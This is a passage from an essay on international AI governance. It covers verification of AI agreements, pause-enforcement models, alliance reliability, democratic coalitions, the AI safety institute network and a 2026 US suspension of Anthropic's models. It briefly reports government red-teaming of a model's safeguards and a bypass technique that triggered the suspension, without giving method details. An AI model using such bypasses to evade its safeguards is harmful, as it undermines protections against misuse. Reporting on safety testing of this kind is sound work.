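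**Internal use of models** is largely invisible from abroad. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that companies will use the world's most advanced systems in-house before anyone else can. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) reports that companies already increasingly rely on such models for their own AI research. A country could therefore keep a promise not to release a dangerous model while its companies used that model to build the next one.

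Some laws now require disclosure, such as California's SB 53, which makes frontier AI developers send the authorities quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that the law does not require the test data behind the summaries and provides no independent way to verify them. If California has to rely on what companies in its own territory report, a foreign government has even less evidence to work with.

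**Incidents** are the hardest to check. A foreign government will see no evidence unless the harm spreads abroad or someone discloses it, and even then it may miss the signs, as Australia did in the Medicare case. If only one concealed incident in twenty were discovered, q would be 0.05, less than half of what even the patient state in the example requires.

### Why a pause becomes harder to police

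A pause that inspectors can police today may be too expensive to police in two years. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that stop developing more capable AI but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. One country starts six months behind the other.

If the follower cheats on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen system. If it waits a year, it has more computing power and needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.7 months. By then the gap between the two countries' best systems has not changed, but the leader has less than half as much time to discover a breach and restart its own programme.

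In Gan's main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from a mutual pause before paying for inspections, 3.2 from cheating successfully, and 1 if the other catches it in time and the race resumes. Let x be the probability of catching the cheat in time. A country gains nothing by cheating if 3.2(1 − x) + x is at most 2.5, which requires x to be at least 0.32. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to search more intensively to keep x at that level. Eventually, after 18.9 months in this example, the inspections cost more than the countries gain from the pause, and at least one of them would rather have no agreement.

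| Assumption changed | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None (main example) | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries also do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | never |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
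| The countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | never |

Equal safety research helps the agreement last longer because it makes the pause safer and more valuable to both sides. Close rivals have less time to respond to each other, so they need more monitoring from the start. All of these dates fall well short of the five-year pause (2035 to 2040) in a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose scenario Gan uses.

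The exact months deserve little weight, because Gan chose the payoffs and costs as illustrations and says some of them are not based on evidence. When Gan replaces the game's mild risks with the scenario's much higher catastrophe risks, cooperation can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The model also leaves out false alarms, which would shorten the agreement. A 32% chance of getting caught would deter a government that weighs its payoffs as the model assumes, but a government that cheated anyway would still go undetected about two times in three.

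The general result, that a country that cheats can move faster if it has more chips, is more convincing. In Gan's equations, the catch-up time shrinks only because computing power keeps growing, so it would stay constant if the pause also stopped both countries from adding chips. That would require reliable chip tracking, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider feasible for new chips.

### What inspection gives away

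Even with better sensors, a state may have good reasons to keep inspectors out. According to Gan, Coe and Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to show each side that the other is complying can threaten security. Inspectors must see enough to satisfy the state that sent them, but not so much that they endanger the state they are visiting. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions, even if both states would keep the agreement.

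This could easily happen with AI. To confirm that a company has trained only what it declared, inspectors might want to examine the model, its training data and its code. But a model, unlike a missile, is a file that an inspector could copy and take away. A rival could even use a list of data centres to choose what to sabotage. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without safeguards could also hinder innovation and concentrate power among those who run it.

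Engineers may be able to reduce the conflict. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes data centres with special chips and no connection to the outside world. Only brief, verifiable statements that the site had complied would leave it. A power meter likewise reveals much less than access to a model. But the special chips provide no information about sites that lack them, so a state that wanted to rule out hidden sites would still have to search its rival's territory in some way.

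Chatham House, a British think tank, considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for both the United States and China at present. It argues that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes. The United States, in its account, has no incentive to restrain its AI companies by treaty, because it is home to many of the largest and can regulate them itself. It adds that both governments see AI as a way to gain a strategic advantage that no rival could match.

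Better technology could solve only part of this problem. As Chatham House describes it, China objects to a particular kind of access, which inspectors do not need if they measure electricity from outside. The American objection has little to do with exposure, so less intrusive inspections would not overcome it. Washington would first have to conclude that a treaty offers something its own laws cannot. Chatham House suspects that durable governance may emerge only after a crisis makes inaction more harmful than coordination.

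In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) take a more modest approach, advising rivals to choose subjects on which cooperation carries little risk. They warn that joint research on the wrong subject could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, or expose secrets, for example when researchers test whether a model can help build biological weapons. A partner could also plant a hidden weakness in software that both sides use.

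Bucknall and colleagues conclude that research on verification methods and shared protocols may be particularly suitable for international cooperation. A better way to read a power meter, for example, does not make anyone's models more capable. Both sides also need to understand a verification method before either will trust its results, so keeping it secret would defeat the purpose.

There are precedents from the Cold War. In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods for verifying nuclear agreements, which helped arms control progress. In the early 1960s the United States also gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Washington also had little need to check whether Moscow used them, since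 Moscow had its own reasons to prevent an accidental war.

Scientists from the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are already used to working together. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, although cooperation between the two governments has been much more limited. Joint research on verification could make later promises easier to check. But it would not make either government accept inspectors, and the subjects on which the two sides most need reassurance are unlikely to be safe to share.

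### The promises that nobody can check

In many of the exchanges of promises discussed so far, one side would still have no reliable way to check whether the other had kept its part. This can be called unverifiable reciprocity. A promise to report incidents is the clearest case. When two sides exchange testing methods, each can try out what it receives but cannot tell whether the other has kept back its best methods.

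A promise to keep humans in command of military decisions is no easier to verify. Other countries can see a missile launch, but not whether an officer considered the decision or simply approved a machine's recommendation. Inspectors can partly verify a limit on AI development, but mainly at large sites they already know about.

States can check whether a promise of mutual help was kept, because everyone will see whether the help arrives. But a state finds out only after a disaster, when it can no longer make other arrangements.

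Finke expects reputation to be the main reason to comply with an AI agreement when the signatories cannot halt each other's development. But a state's reputation suffers only from breaches that others discover, so reputation does not make up for being unable to check compliance.

If q is zero, the condition for cooperation can hold only if T is no larger than R, so B will keep its promise only if it does at least as well by keeping it as by breaking it undetected. Inspectors cannot tell A whether this is true of B, so A has to judge from what it knows of B's interests, values or identity, or from a belief that B feels bound by its word.

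## Shared democratic values as the basis

A state may be unable to check whether another state reports its AI incidents, but it knows what kind of government the other has. If both are democracies, the first state has two possible reasons to rely on the second, and people who speak of "like-minded" partners often confuse them. One is that the second state wants the same outcome and would act the same way without an agreement. The other is that democracies find it harder to break their promises, even ones they regret.

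### Wanting the same outcome

In the earlier example, B does better by staying silent when its turn comes, because reporting leaves it 2 units worse off. But if B's voters want to know about dangerous AI failures, and satisfying them is worth 3 units to B's government, reporting brings B a net gain of 1 unit. A can then count on B's reports without having to trust B.

If satisfying the voters is worth only 1, reporting still leaves B worse off by 1. B shares A's wish for openness but does better by staying silent, so A must again rely on a promise it cannot check.

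Shared values replace trust only when they matter more to a country than what it gives up by keeping a promise. This is most likely when the promise requires little sacrifice, such as one to exchange harmless testing methods. Two democracies can agree completely about elections and free speech while each hopes that the other will pay for safety testing.

### Why a democracy might keep a costly promise

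The second argument is that democratic leaders find it harder to break promises they would rather not keep. They make many of their promises in public, and a legislature often has to ratify a treaty. A leader who breaks a commitment may face hostile newspapers, a lawsuit or defeat at the next election. An autocrat has less to fear from any of these.

Let k be the cost to B's government if people find out that it broke a promise, and let q be the probability that they find out. On a single occasion, B keeps its promise if

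qk ≥ T − R.

In the example, T − R is 2, so a k of 2 is enough to deter B from a breach that is certain to become public. If only one breach in twenty becomes public, k has to be 40, and it is hard to imagine voters caring that much about a missing incident report.

Democracy may raise q as well as k, since journalists and employees can speak more freely. But democracies also have official secrets, and their companies have confidentiality agreements. The argument works best for promises that everyone can see have been broken, such as a promise to help after a disaster.

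The argument also works better for treaties than for statements of intent, and governments have made most of their AI promises in declarations that no parliament votes on. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025), a commentary from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, lists one binding agreement among the many voluntary ones, the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention. That convention lets its members leave out activities that protect their national security, and many promises about frontier AI would fall under this exemption.

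### How often allies keep their word

Military alliances are a better test, because states have put promises of future help in writing for centuries and historians can check whether they kept them when war came.

Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that allies kept their commitments about 75% of the time. She compared what each treaty required with what the ally did in wars from 1816 to 1944. For example, a state that had promised help against one named enemy did not break its commitment by staying out of a war with another. Sabrosky (1980) had checked only whether allies fought alongside each other, and found that they did 27% of the time.

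Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) revised the data and extended them to 2003 in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*. They found that states fulfilled only 50% of their alliance commitments in war overall, and that the rate dropped sharply after the Second World War.

| Count | Period | Commitments kept |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 1816–1944 | about 75% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–1944 | 66% |
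| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1945–2003 | 22% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | 50% |

For defence pacts, which most resemble a promise of help after an AI disaster, they found a rate of 41% over the whole period.

These figures probably make alliances look worse than they are, because only an attack tests an alliance, and attackers prefer victims whose allies seem unlikely to help. In a hypothetical group of 100 alliances, 80 are firm, with members who would always keep their word, and 20 are weak, with members who would do so one time in five. If attackers test 5% of the firm alliances and half of the weak ones, there will be 14 wars, and allies will keep their promises in 6 of them. The recorded rate would be 43%, although members would have kept 84% of their promises if every alliance had been tested.

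Any record of promises about AI would have the same problem, because if a promise of help discouraged attacks with AI systems, nobody would see it kept.

### Whether democracies keep it more often

The totals above cover every kind of government, but Leeds also asked which states break their promises. Alliances are hard to make and damaging to break, so Leeds expected governments to sign mostly those they intended to honour, and to break them when something important had changed since the signing, such as a member's power or political institutions. Leeds also expected more breaches from states that suffer less for them. The study found support for both ideas, and great powers and non-democracies were more likely to break their word.

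That is evidence for the second argument, but it is awkward for a coalition led by Washington. The United States is a democracy, which Leeds associates with keeping promises, but it is also a major power, which Leeds associates with breaking them. In AI, circumstances may also change a great deal between signing an agreement and having to honour it.

Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) argue in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* that democracies may be less reliable allies than other states. They dispute other researchers' inference that democracies are more reliable because alliances between them last longer. States use alliances to make their promises more believable, they argue, and a state that everyone already believed would have less need of one. A long-lasting treaty may therefore reflect how useful its members find a written promise, and be weak evidence that they would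 keep it.

They also give a reason to expect democracies to be less reliable allies. Majorities change, so the voters who have to honor a promise may not be those who supported making it. In their data, democracies were less likely than other states to join a war on an ally's side. But this measure is looser than Leeds's, since an ally can stay out of a war without violating its treaty.

Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) tested the point about changing majorities using data on alliances between 1919 and 1989. When a new leader depended on different social groups from the previous leader, non-democracies became more likely to break their alliances, but democracies did not. This counts against Gartzke and Gleditsch's explanation, at least for formal treaties that a legislature and a civil service help maintain.

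A third position is that democracy makes no difference to whether states keep their alliance commitments. In *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, Nieman and Gibler (2023) point out that democracies cluster in regions that have become peaceful, above all Western Europe. Alliances there are seldom tested, so democracies have few opportunities to break them. Once Nieman and Gibler account for this, democracies are as reliable as other states, and the danger of their surroundings predicts whether allies keep their word better than democracy does. They note that France abandoned Czechoslovakia in 1938 even though both were democracies.

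After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Poland, one of NATO's eastern members, raised its military budget by 60% and asked the United States to station nuclear weapons there. The United States, a democracy, had publicly ratified a promise to defend its allies, and President Biden had repeated it, pledging to defend every inch of the alliance's territory, but Poland still wanted something more tangible.

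*Taking Democratic Differences Seriously* found that alliances formed during conflicts were especially unreliable. If this carries over to AI, agreements that governments rush to reach after a disaster may also be unreliable.

Nieman and Gibler's account seems the most persuasive of the three, because it explains why democracies look reliable in some studies without assuming that they are. But even if Leeds is right that democracies are more likely to honour defence treaties, A could infer little from that about incident reports, because it is easier to see whether an army arrives than whether a state has reported its incidents honestly.

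### The case for a coalition of democracies

The best-known proposal to build AI policy on shared values comes from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Amodei worried that AI would give autocrats better tools for propaganda and surveillance, and saw no guarantee that it would favour democracy and peace. He proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would try to gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily.

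The coalition would secure its own supply chain, develop AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use its lead in AI to gain military superiority, and it would share the other benefits of AI with any country that supported its strategy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they did better by accepting the same offer than by continuing to compete.

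A coalition of democracies that included the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could enforce some rules without having to trust outsiders, because companies in those places control most of the steps in making advanced chips. Its members already share military secrets, which makes it easier to share dangerous test results. A small group with similar laws should also agree on terms faster than the whole world would.

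Kerry and colleagues make a similar prediction without endorsing Amodei's plan. They expect cooperation to be deepest within like-minded economic and security alliances, and broader groups to find less common ground, because governments see AI as important to national security. They describe cooperation between the United States and China on AI as tentative and narrow.

Amodei has since put more emphasis on cooperation. In June 2026, days after the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models, he urged the leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, to choose international cooperation over unilateral action and to "resist the temptation to splinter", according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). His appeal fits the entente because he was asking democracies to stay together. The call in September to slow AI development fits less well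 with a plan to develop it quickly, although a coalition with a large enough lead could slow down without losing it.

### Who is missing, and who pays

An entente of democracies leaves out China, which has some of the leading AI developers. Its members could share incident reports and test each other's models, but an accident in a Chinese laboratory could still harm them, and China would not have promised to warn them. Kerry and colleagues think any wider agreement on military AI has to begin with Washington and Beijing, because no broader consensus is possible without them.

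The plan may also make China's restraint less likely. In a stag hunt, China would hold back only if it thought the United States would probably hold back too. A public strategy of gaining military superiority gives China a reason to doubt this. Amodei could reply that the coalition loses nothing by racing because China would race anyway. But the strategy only assumes that China would race, and whether the other side would race is what Washington and Beijing most need to know about each other.

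The coalition's members would also have to decide who bears the costs. Keeping chip-making equipment from China costs Dutch and Japanese manufacturers sales, while much of the benefit goes to American AI companies. A member with no frontier developer might want strict safety testing and a member with several might not, even if both are committed to democracy. This is Fearon's bargaining problem again, and agreeing on values does not solve it.

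Under the offer, outsiders would also have to support the coalition now and wait for most of the benefits until later, when the coalition had its lead and needed their support less. Smaller members would be in much the same position, because the most capable systems would belong to American companies under American law. An entente would therefore need trust among its members as well as superiority over the countries outside it.

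### From Bletchley to Paris

If shared values were the main basis for cooperation on AI, democracies should sign agreements together and autocracies should mostly stay out. Governments followed this pattern only once at the first three AI summits.

| Text | Signatories | China | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | signed | signed | signed |
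| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | not a signatory | signed | signed |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | about 60 countries and the EU | signed | refused | refused |

The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration recognised that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and resolved to work together to understand the risks. China could sign partly because the declaration imposed no deadlines, inspections or penalties and did not require governments to share a political system. On the second day of the summit, a smaller group without China backed government testing of new models, which is a more demanding form of cooperation.

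The Seoul Declaration came from that smaller circle. Its signatories were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. They called for cooperation on AI to protect and promote democratic values, the rule of law and human rights. Yet Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights around the world, classes Singapore as only "partly free". Singapore's technical expertise and good relations with the other signatories seem to have mattered more to its inclusion than its elections did.

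At the Paris summit, France and India signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI alongside China, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The American objection was broader. Vice President JD Vance said there that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes his speech as the start of a confrontational relationship with the European Union.

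Neither refusal broke a promise, since nobody had agreed in advance to sign. But some democracies signed and others refused. The United States had also changed its government between Seoul and Paris, which fits a pattern Gartzke and Gleditsch describe, in which one majority supports an international project and the next has other priorities. The findings of Leeds, Mattes and Vogel are less reassuring here than for military alliances, because the earlier declarations were not treaties and did not bind the new administration.

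### The safety institutes

Officials and scientists kept working together while their leaders disagreed. After the Bletchley summit, several governments set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Leaders agreed to connect these institutes at the Seoul summit. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

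Before that meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes had jointly tested one of Meta's Llama models to see whether they would get comparable results. A second exercise tested models in ten languages, because safeguards that work in English may fail in others. A third tested AI agents, including whether they leak sensitive information or assist with fraud.

This work is useful but does not require much trust. The first two exercises used models that anyone could download, so no government revealed a secret or had to wait years for a partner to return a favour. Each institute could also see what the others had contributed. The network is a good example of the first argument for shared values, in which the members want the same thing and face few obstacles to doing it.

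In February 2025 the British institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security", and in June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name drops "safety" and describes the part of the work the members could still agree on.

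The network's condition in 2026 is harder to judge. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?*, a commentary from July 2026, says that governments and research organisations increasingly develop their own testing methods, which makes results difficult to compare. It says that institutes should become parts of an international network "rather than isolated national projects", and that AI incidents are reported inconsistently, if at all. The commentary gives no figures and argues for more institutions, so it is weak evidence of decline. But the members do not seem to have built a way to exchange warnings, which would demand much more of them than joint tests do.

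Some individual members cooperated more closely. Before Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute were among those who spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Britain lost access to the model within days of its release.

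### The suspension of June 2026

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were Anthropic's most advanced models. They were the same underlying system, but Fable had safeguards against misuse, mainly hacking, and Anthropic offered it to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a limited group.

At 5:21 pm on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company switched the models off for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The government did not publish the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export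 Controls Directive"*, so most of what is known about its contents comes from Anthropic.

Anthropic said the US government was worried about a way to get around Fable's safeguards. It said the technique exposed only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the government's action the first known US use of export controls on a specific frontier model for national security reasons.

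The order made no distinction between allies and rivals. DW reports that Britain asked for an exemption and Washington refused. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*, quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, who found it absurd that an administration willing to export advanced chips to China would ban Britain from using America's best models.

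The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. Axios reports that the department can withdraw access again whenever it chooses.

No treaty promised US allies access to these models, so it would be too strong to say that the United States broke its word. The order may not even have been about allies. The administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic for months over the company's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, and Fortune (2026) suggests that the harm to foreign customers may have been incidental.

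That explanation should not reassure an ally much, because it would mean that a quarrel between a president and a company could cut off a friendly country overnight. None of the checks that are supposed to make democracies reliable applied in time. No legislature had voted, no ally is publicly known to have been consulted, and there was no public text for a newspaper or court to examine. American openness did help afterwards, when Anthropic could publish its objections and more than 170 technology executives signed an open letter against the order. A company in an autocracy could not expect to protest so openly, but the protests came too late to prevent the suspension.

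### Trusting Washington less and relying on it anyway

Allied leaders reacted strongly. French President Emmanuel Macron said France would not buy models from companies if someone could switch off access overnight, according to DW. Politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal, a French centrist, and Geert Wilders, a Dutch far-right leader, called for European control over AI (Shamir, 2026, *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*). Semafor reported that European leaders agreed that Europe should build its own frontier models.

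Some had begun to reduce their dependence before June. The European Parliament had replaced Google's search engine with a French one, and Germany, France and the Netherlands had moved some public-sector systems away from Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). Substitutes exist for these services, but Europe is much further from having one for frontier AI. DW cites Clemens Fuest, president of the German economic institute ifo, as saying that Europe controls less than 5% of the world's AI infrastructure, compared with 75% for the United States and 15% for China.

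European governments' next steps were therefore milder than their statements had been. In late June, while the order was still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. On 1 July, the day after the order ended, a European Commission spokesman said the Commission looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos. The Commission also insisted that its own laws were not up for negotiation.

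The suspension seems to have reduced allies' trust in Washington much more than their reliance on it. Allies can keep relying on a partner they trust less for as long as they have no good alternative. A government in this position will accept what its partner offers, but it has less reason to give anything valuable first, such as an early report of an embarrassing incident, because it is less confident that Washington will return the favour.

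The United States has also become more open about what it wants from its partners. Axios writes that shared values and security interests held these alliances together for decades but are no longer enough under Trump, because the White House now asks how a partner can help the United States win the AI race. By that standard, a wealthy autocracy may be a better partner than a poor democracy. An official of the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy, told Axios that "trusted partners" should help shape controls on AI instead of having them imposed. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at the Canadian AI company Cohere, said that governments were deciding to work with the American system where they could and build around it otherwise.

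## Shared identity as the basis

Two states can hold the same principles without seeing each other as members of one community. Japan already had a democratic constitution in 1952, when John Foster Dulles, soon to be US Secretary of State, thought that it and the United States had a common destiny. But he still placed Japan outside the Western "community of race, religion and political institutions", according to *Why is There No NATO in Asia?* (Hemmer and Katzenstein, 2002).

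A sense of community changes the earlier example, in which B loses 2 units by reporting an incident and A gains 5. Suppose B values each unit that A gains as w units of its own. Reporting is then worthwhile for B if 5w is at least 2, so w must be at least 0.4.

B can therefore care much less about A than about itself and still report, even if nobody could ever find out that it had stayed silent. This makes shared identity an attractive basis for promises that inspectors cannot check. But A cannot observe how much B cares about it, and the citizens who feel close to A may have no say in whether an official sends an embarrassing report.

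### How contact could create a community

The political scientist Karl Deutsch and several colleagues developed the best-known version of this idea in *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area* (1957). They studied security communities, groups of states that are confident they will settle their disputes without force. Deutsch thought these communities depended on "we-feeling", a sense of belonging together, and on their members' readiness to respond to each other's needs.

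Later scholars described how states might get there. Pesu and Sinkkonen (2023), in *Trans-atlantic (mis)trust in perspective*, draw on this work, and the process they describe has roughly five steps:

1. Governments and citizens deal with each other often and learn what the others want.
2. Good experiences lead them to expect cooperation in return.
3. Institutions set rules, monitor members and give officials a place to learn each other's views.
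4. Leaders keep describing the partners as trustworthy, until most people take it for granted.
5. Members come to see themselves as one group. They define some of their interests together and trust each other more easily than they trust outsiders.

Members should then be able to cooperate in more demanding ways. The process need not be limited to the West, and a collection edited by Adler and Barnett has chapters on the Gulf, Southeast Asia and South America.

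Shared identity may lead states to cooperate, but cooperation may also create shared identity, so when two states have both, it is hard to tell which caused the other. The best evidence would come from a government that had similar reasons to cooperate with two groups of states but identified with only one of them.

### Why the United States built NATO only in Europe

Constructivists have used NATO to make their case. Risse-Kappen (1996, quoted in Pesu and Sinkkonen) argued that the alliance rests on "common values and a collective identity of liberal democracies", citing how the allies treated each other in crises. On Risse-Kappen's reading, American leaders in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 treated the safety of their allies, above all West Berlin, almost as their own. When Britain and France deceived Washington about their attack on Egypt in 1956, the American anger suggested that allies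 believed they owed each other consultation.

American self-interest could also explain this evidence. A United States that cared only about its own power would still have wanted to keep West Berlin, because losing it would have made every other American guarantee less believable.

Hemmer and Katzenstein have a better test, because they compare two regions. NATO members treat an attack on one as an attack on all and have a joint military command. The eight members of the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO), founded in 1954, made a much weaker promise, to treat an attack only as a threat to peace and safety. They had no unified command and acted individually. Elsewhere in Asia, the United States made separate alliances with countries such as Japan. Many Asian governments wanted something like NATO, but American officials were so opposed that they tried to stop people using the name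 SEATO.

Several explanations work for one region but have trouble with the other:

| Why the US might have avoided a NATO in Asia | Hemmer and Katzenstein's objection |
|---|---|
| It did not want weak allies to limit its freedom of action | European allies were also far weaker after the war |
| Asian countries feared Japan | Europeans feared Germany, but Washington pressed them to work with it |
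| Asia faced insurgencies, Europe a Soviet invasion | Washington also worked multilaterally in Europe when it mainly feared subversion there |

The Korean War does not fit the last explanation well, because an invasion in Asia led NATO to build up its forces but did not lead to a similar alliance in Asia.

Hemmer and Katzenstein think identity explains much of the remaining difference. They rely mostly on what officials said and wrote. Robert Lovett, a senior State Department official, said that a common Western approach held the treaty together more than the Soviet threat did. Will Clayton, a former official who supported NATO, hoped it would lead to a union of countries that shared American ideals and were "composed of the white race". A State Department memo on a possible Pacific pact warned that joint Western action would imply that Americans saw Asians as inferiors, and added, "that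 is indeed our attitude".

The memo is stronger evidence than the speeches because nobody wrote it to win votes. Officials who praised a common civilisation were trying to persuade a sceptical Congress. Hemmer and Katzenstein acknowledge that talk of a North Atlantic community was partly a political tool. Before 1948, State Department officials had hardly ever referred to such a region. The British foreign minister, Ernest Bevin, saw that Americans would be more willing to join a "North Atlantic" alliance than a "European" one.

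NATO membership did not always follow shared identity. Portugal was a dictatorship, but the American military wanted to use its islands, the Azores. Italy joined for strategic reasons despite having no Atlantic coast. The United States declined to work through a NATO-style organisation with Britain and France in Southeast Asia, partly because it did not want to be associated with their colonial rule.

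Latin America is a harder case for the identity explanation. In 1947 the United States signed the Rio Treaty, under which American states treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Yet Hemmer and Katzenstein cite research showing that American policymakers traditionally ranked Latin Americans, like Asians, below Europeans. If a sense of superior identity stopped the United States from making a multilateral promise in Asia, it should have stopped it from making one in Latin America too.

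Other scholars explain the difference between Europe and Asia without appealing to American feelings about the two regions. Acharya (2005), in *Why Is There No NATO in Asia?*, argues that Asian governments developed their own norm against collective defence. *‘We need allies and collective security’* instead stresses Washington's fear that an ally would drag it into a war. On this account, an ally that committed to collective security gave a costly signal that it wanted to defend the existing order. Rathbun's account, based on leaders' general trust in others, also challenges the identity explanation.

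Hemmer and Katzenstein claim only that identity mattered alongside power and threats. Their comparison supports this claim, but not the stronger one that states need a common identity before they can make general promises to each other. They also call the evidence for where the sense of identity came from "relatively sketchy".

### The cost of trusting only one's own group

Shared identity produces particularized trust, the belief that certain others, usually those who seem like oneself, feel bound to keep their obligations. This trust makes it easier for a member of the group to act first when dealing with other members. But it doesn't extend to outsiders, and it can make cooperation with them harder.

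Psychologists have found that people dividing gains within their own group tend to seek the largest total. With outsiders, they care more about getting more than the other side. Hemmer and Katzenstein report that this happens even when the groups are arbitrary.

A small dislike of the other side's gains can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In the invented race with stag-hunt payoffs, each state gets 4 if both hold back, and a state that races alone gets 3 while its rival gets 0. Suppose each state subtracts v from its own payoff for every unit its rival gets. Mutual restraint is then worth 4 − 4v, but racing alone is still worth 3. If v is above 1/4, each state prefers to race even if it is certain that the other will hold back.

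Drawing a boundary around a group can also damage trust with those left outside. Pesu and Sinkkonen cite Kydd (2001), who found that NATO's enlargement increased trust between old and new members but damaged trust between the alliance and Russia. An AI coalition defined by a common Western identity could likewise damage trust with China, which would see the members drawing closer without knowing how they intended to use their combined strength.

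A common identity also does not remove all doubt among members. Finland and Sweden had close ties and similar interests, but Finns long suspected that Sweden might join NATO without them. The two countries could trust each other deeply in general and still disagree about whether one would keep its word on a particular matter.

Pesu and Sinkkonen use this distinction to explain how NATO survived Donald Trump's first term. They separate trust in an ally on a specific issue from "general trust", a broader trust among members of the group that is similar to particularized trust. European leaders openly doubted that Trump would defend Europe. German Chancellor Angela Merkel said Europe could not fully rely on others, and French President Emmanuel Macron called NATO "brain dead". But Europeans took few steps to replace American protection, and their opinion of the United States recovered under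 President Biden.

The study gives a plausible reason for the limited response. Europeans could distrust the president without distrusting the whole government, because Congress and senior officials kept reassuring them. Annual US spending on the European Deterrence Initiative, which strengthens defences in Europe, also rose from 3.4 billion dollars in 2017 to 6.5 billion in 2019.

Europeans may instead have stayed in the alliance because they had no alternative, as with American AI models in 2026. Their opinion of America may also have improved only because they liked Biden, as Pesu and Sinkkonen partly concede. Pesu and Sinkkonen warn that repeated episodes of mistrust could eventually weaken the alliance, and that leaders who act as "mistrust entrepreneurs" could damage the story its members tell about themselves.

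### Two accounts of who belongs to the West

By 2026 American and European leaders disagreed about what that story was. At the Munich Security Conference in February, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the Atlantic alliance had defended Western civilisation against the Soviet Union and now had to defend it against new threats, including mass migration and what he called the "climate cult". He wanted Europe to help but said the United States would act alone if it did not.

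Graef (2026) argues in *Civilisationism is transforming Europe–US relations* that Rubio defined the West partly by Christianity and white ancestry, along with science and the rule of law. A democratic definition would instead include countries with free elections and individual rights. Both definitions cover much of Europe, but only the democratic one includes Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A coalition based on civilisational identity would have less reason to trust these democracies, although it would need their chip industries.

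It could also treat a European democracy as a bad member because of its migration policy. Graef writes that the 2025 US National Security Strategy warned of Europe's "civilisational erasure" and proposed to restore Europe's confidence, mainly by increasing support for far-right parties. A European government that regards those parties as a threat to democracy would be unlikely to see this as the act of a partner that shares its identity.

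Both sides of the debate over Rubio's speech drew on older language. A supporter of the speech quoted the preamble to the NATO treaty, which mentions both the members' civilisation and the principles of democracy, individual liberty and the rule of law. British Prime Minister Keir Starmer repeated Bevin's description of a "spiritual union" of the West. Starmer and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Rubio's message was compatible with a more independent Europe. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, rejected the claim that Europe faced erasure.

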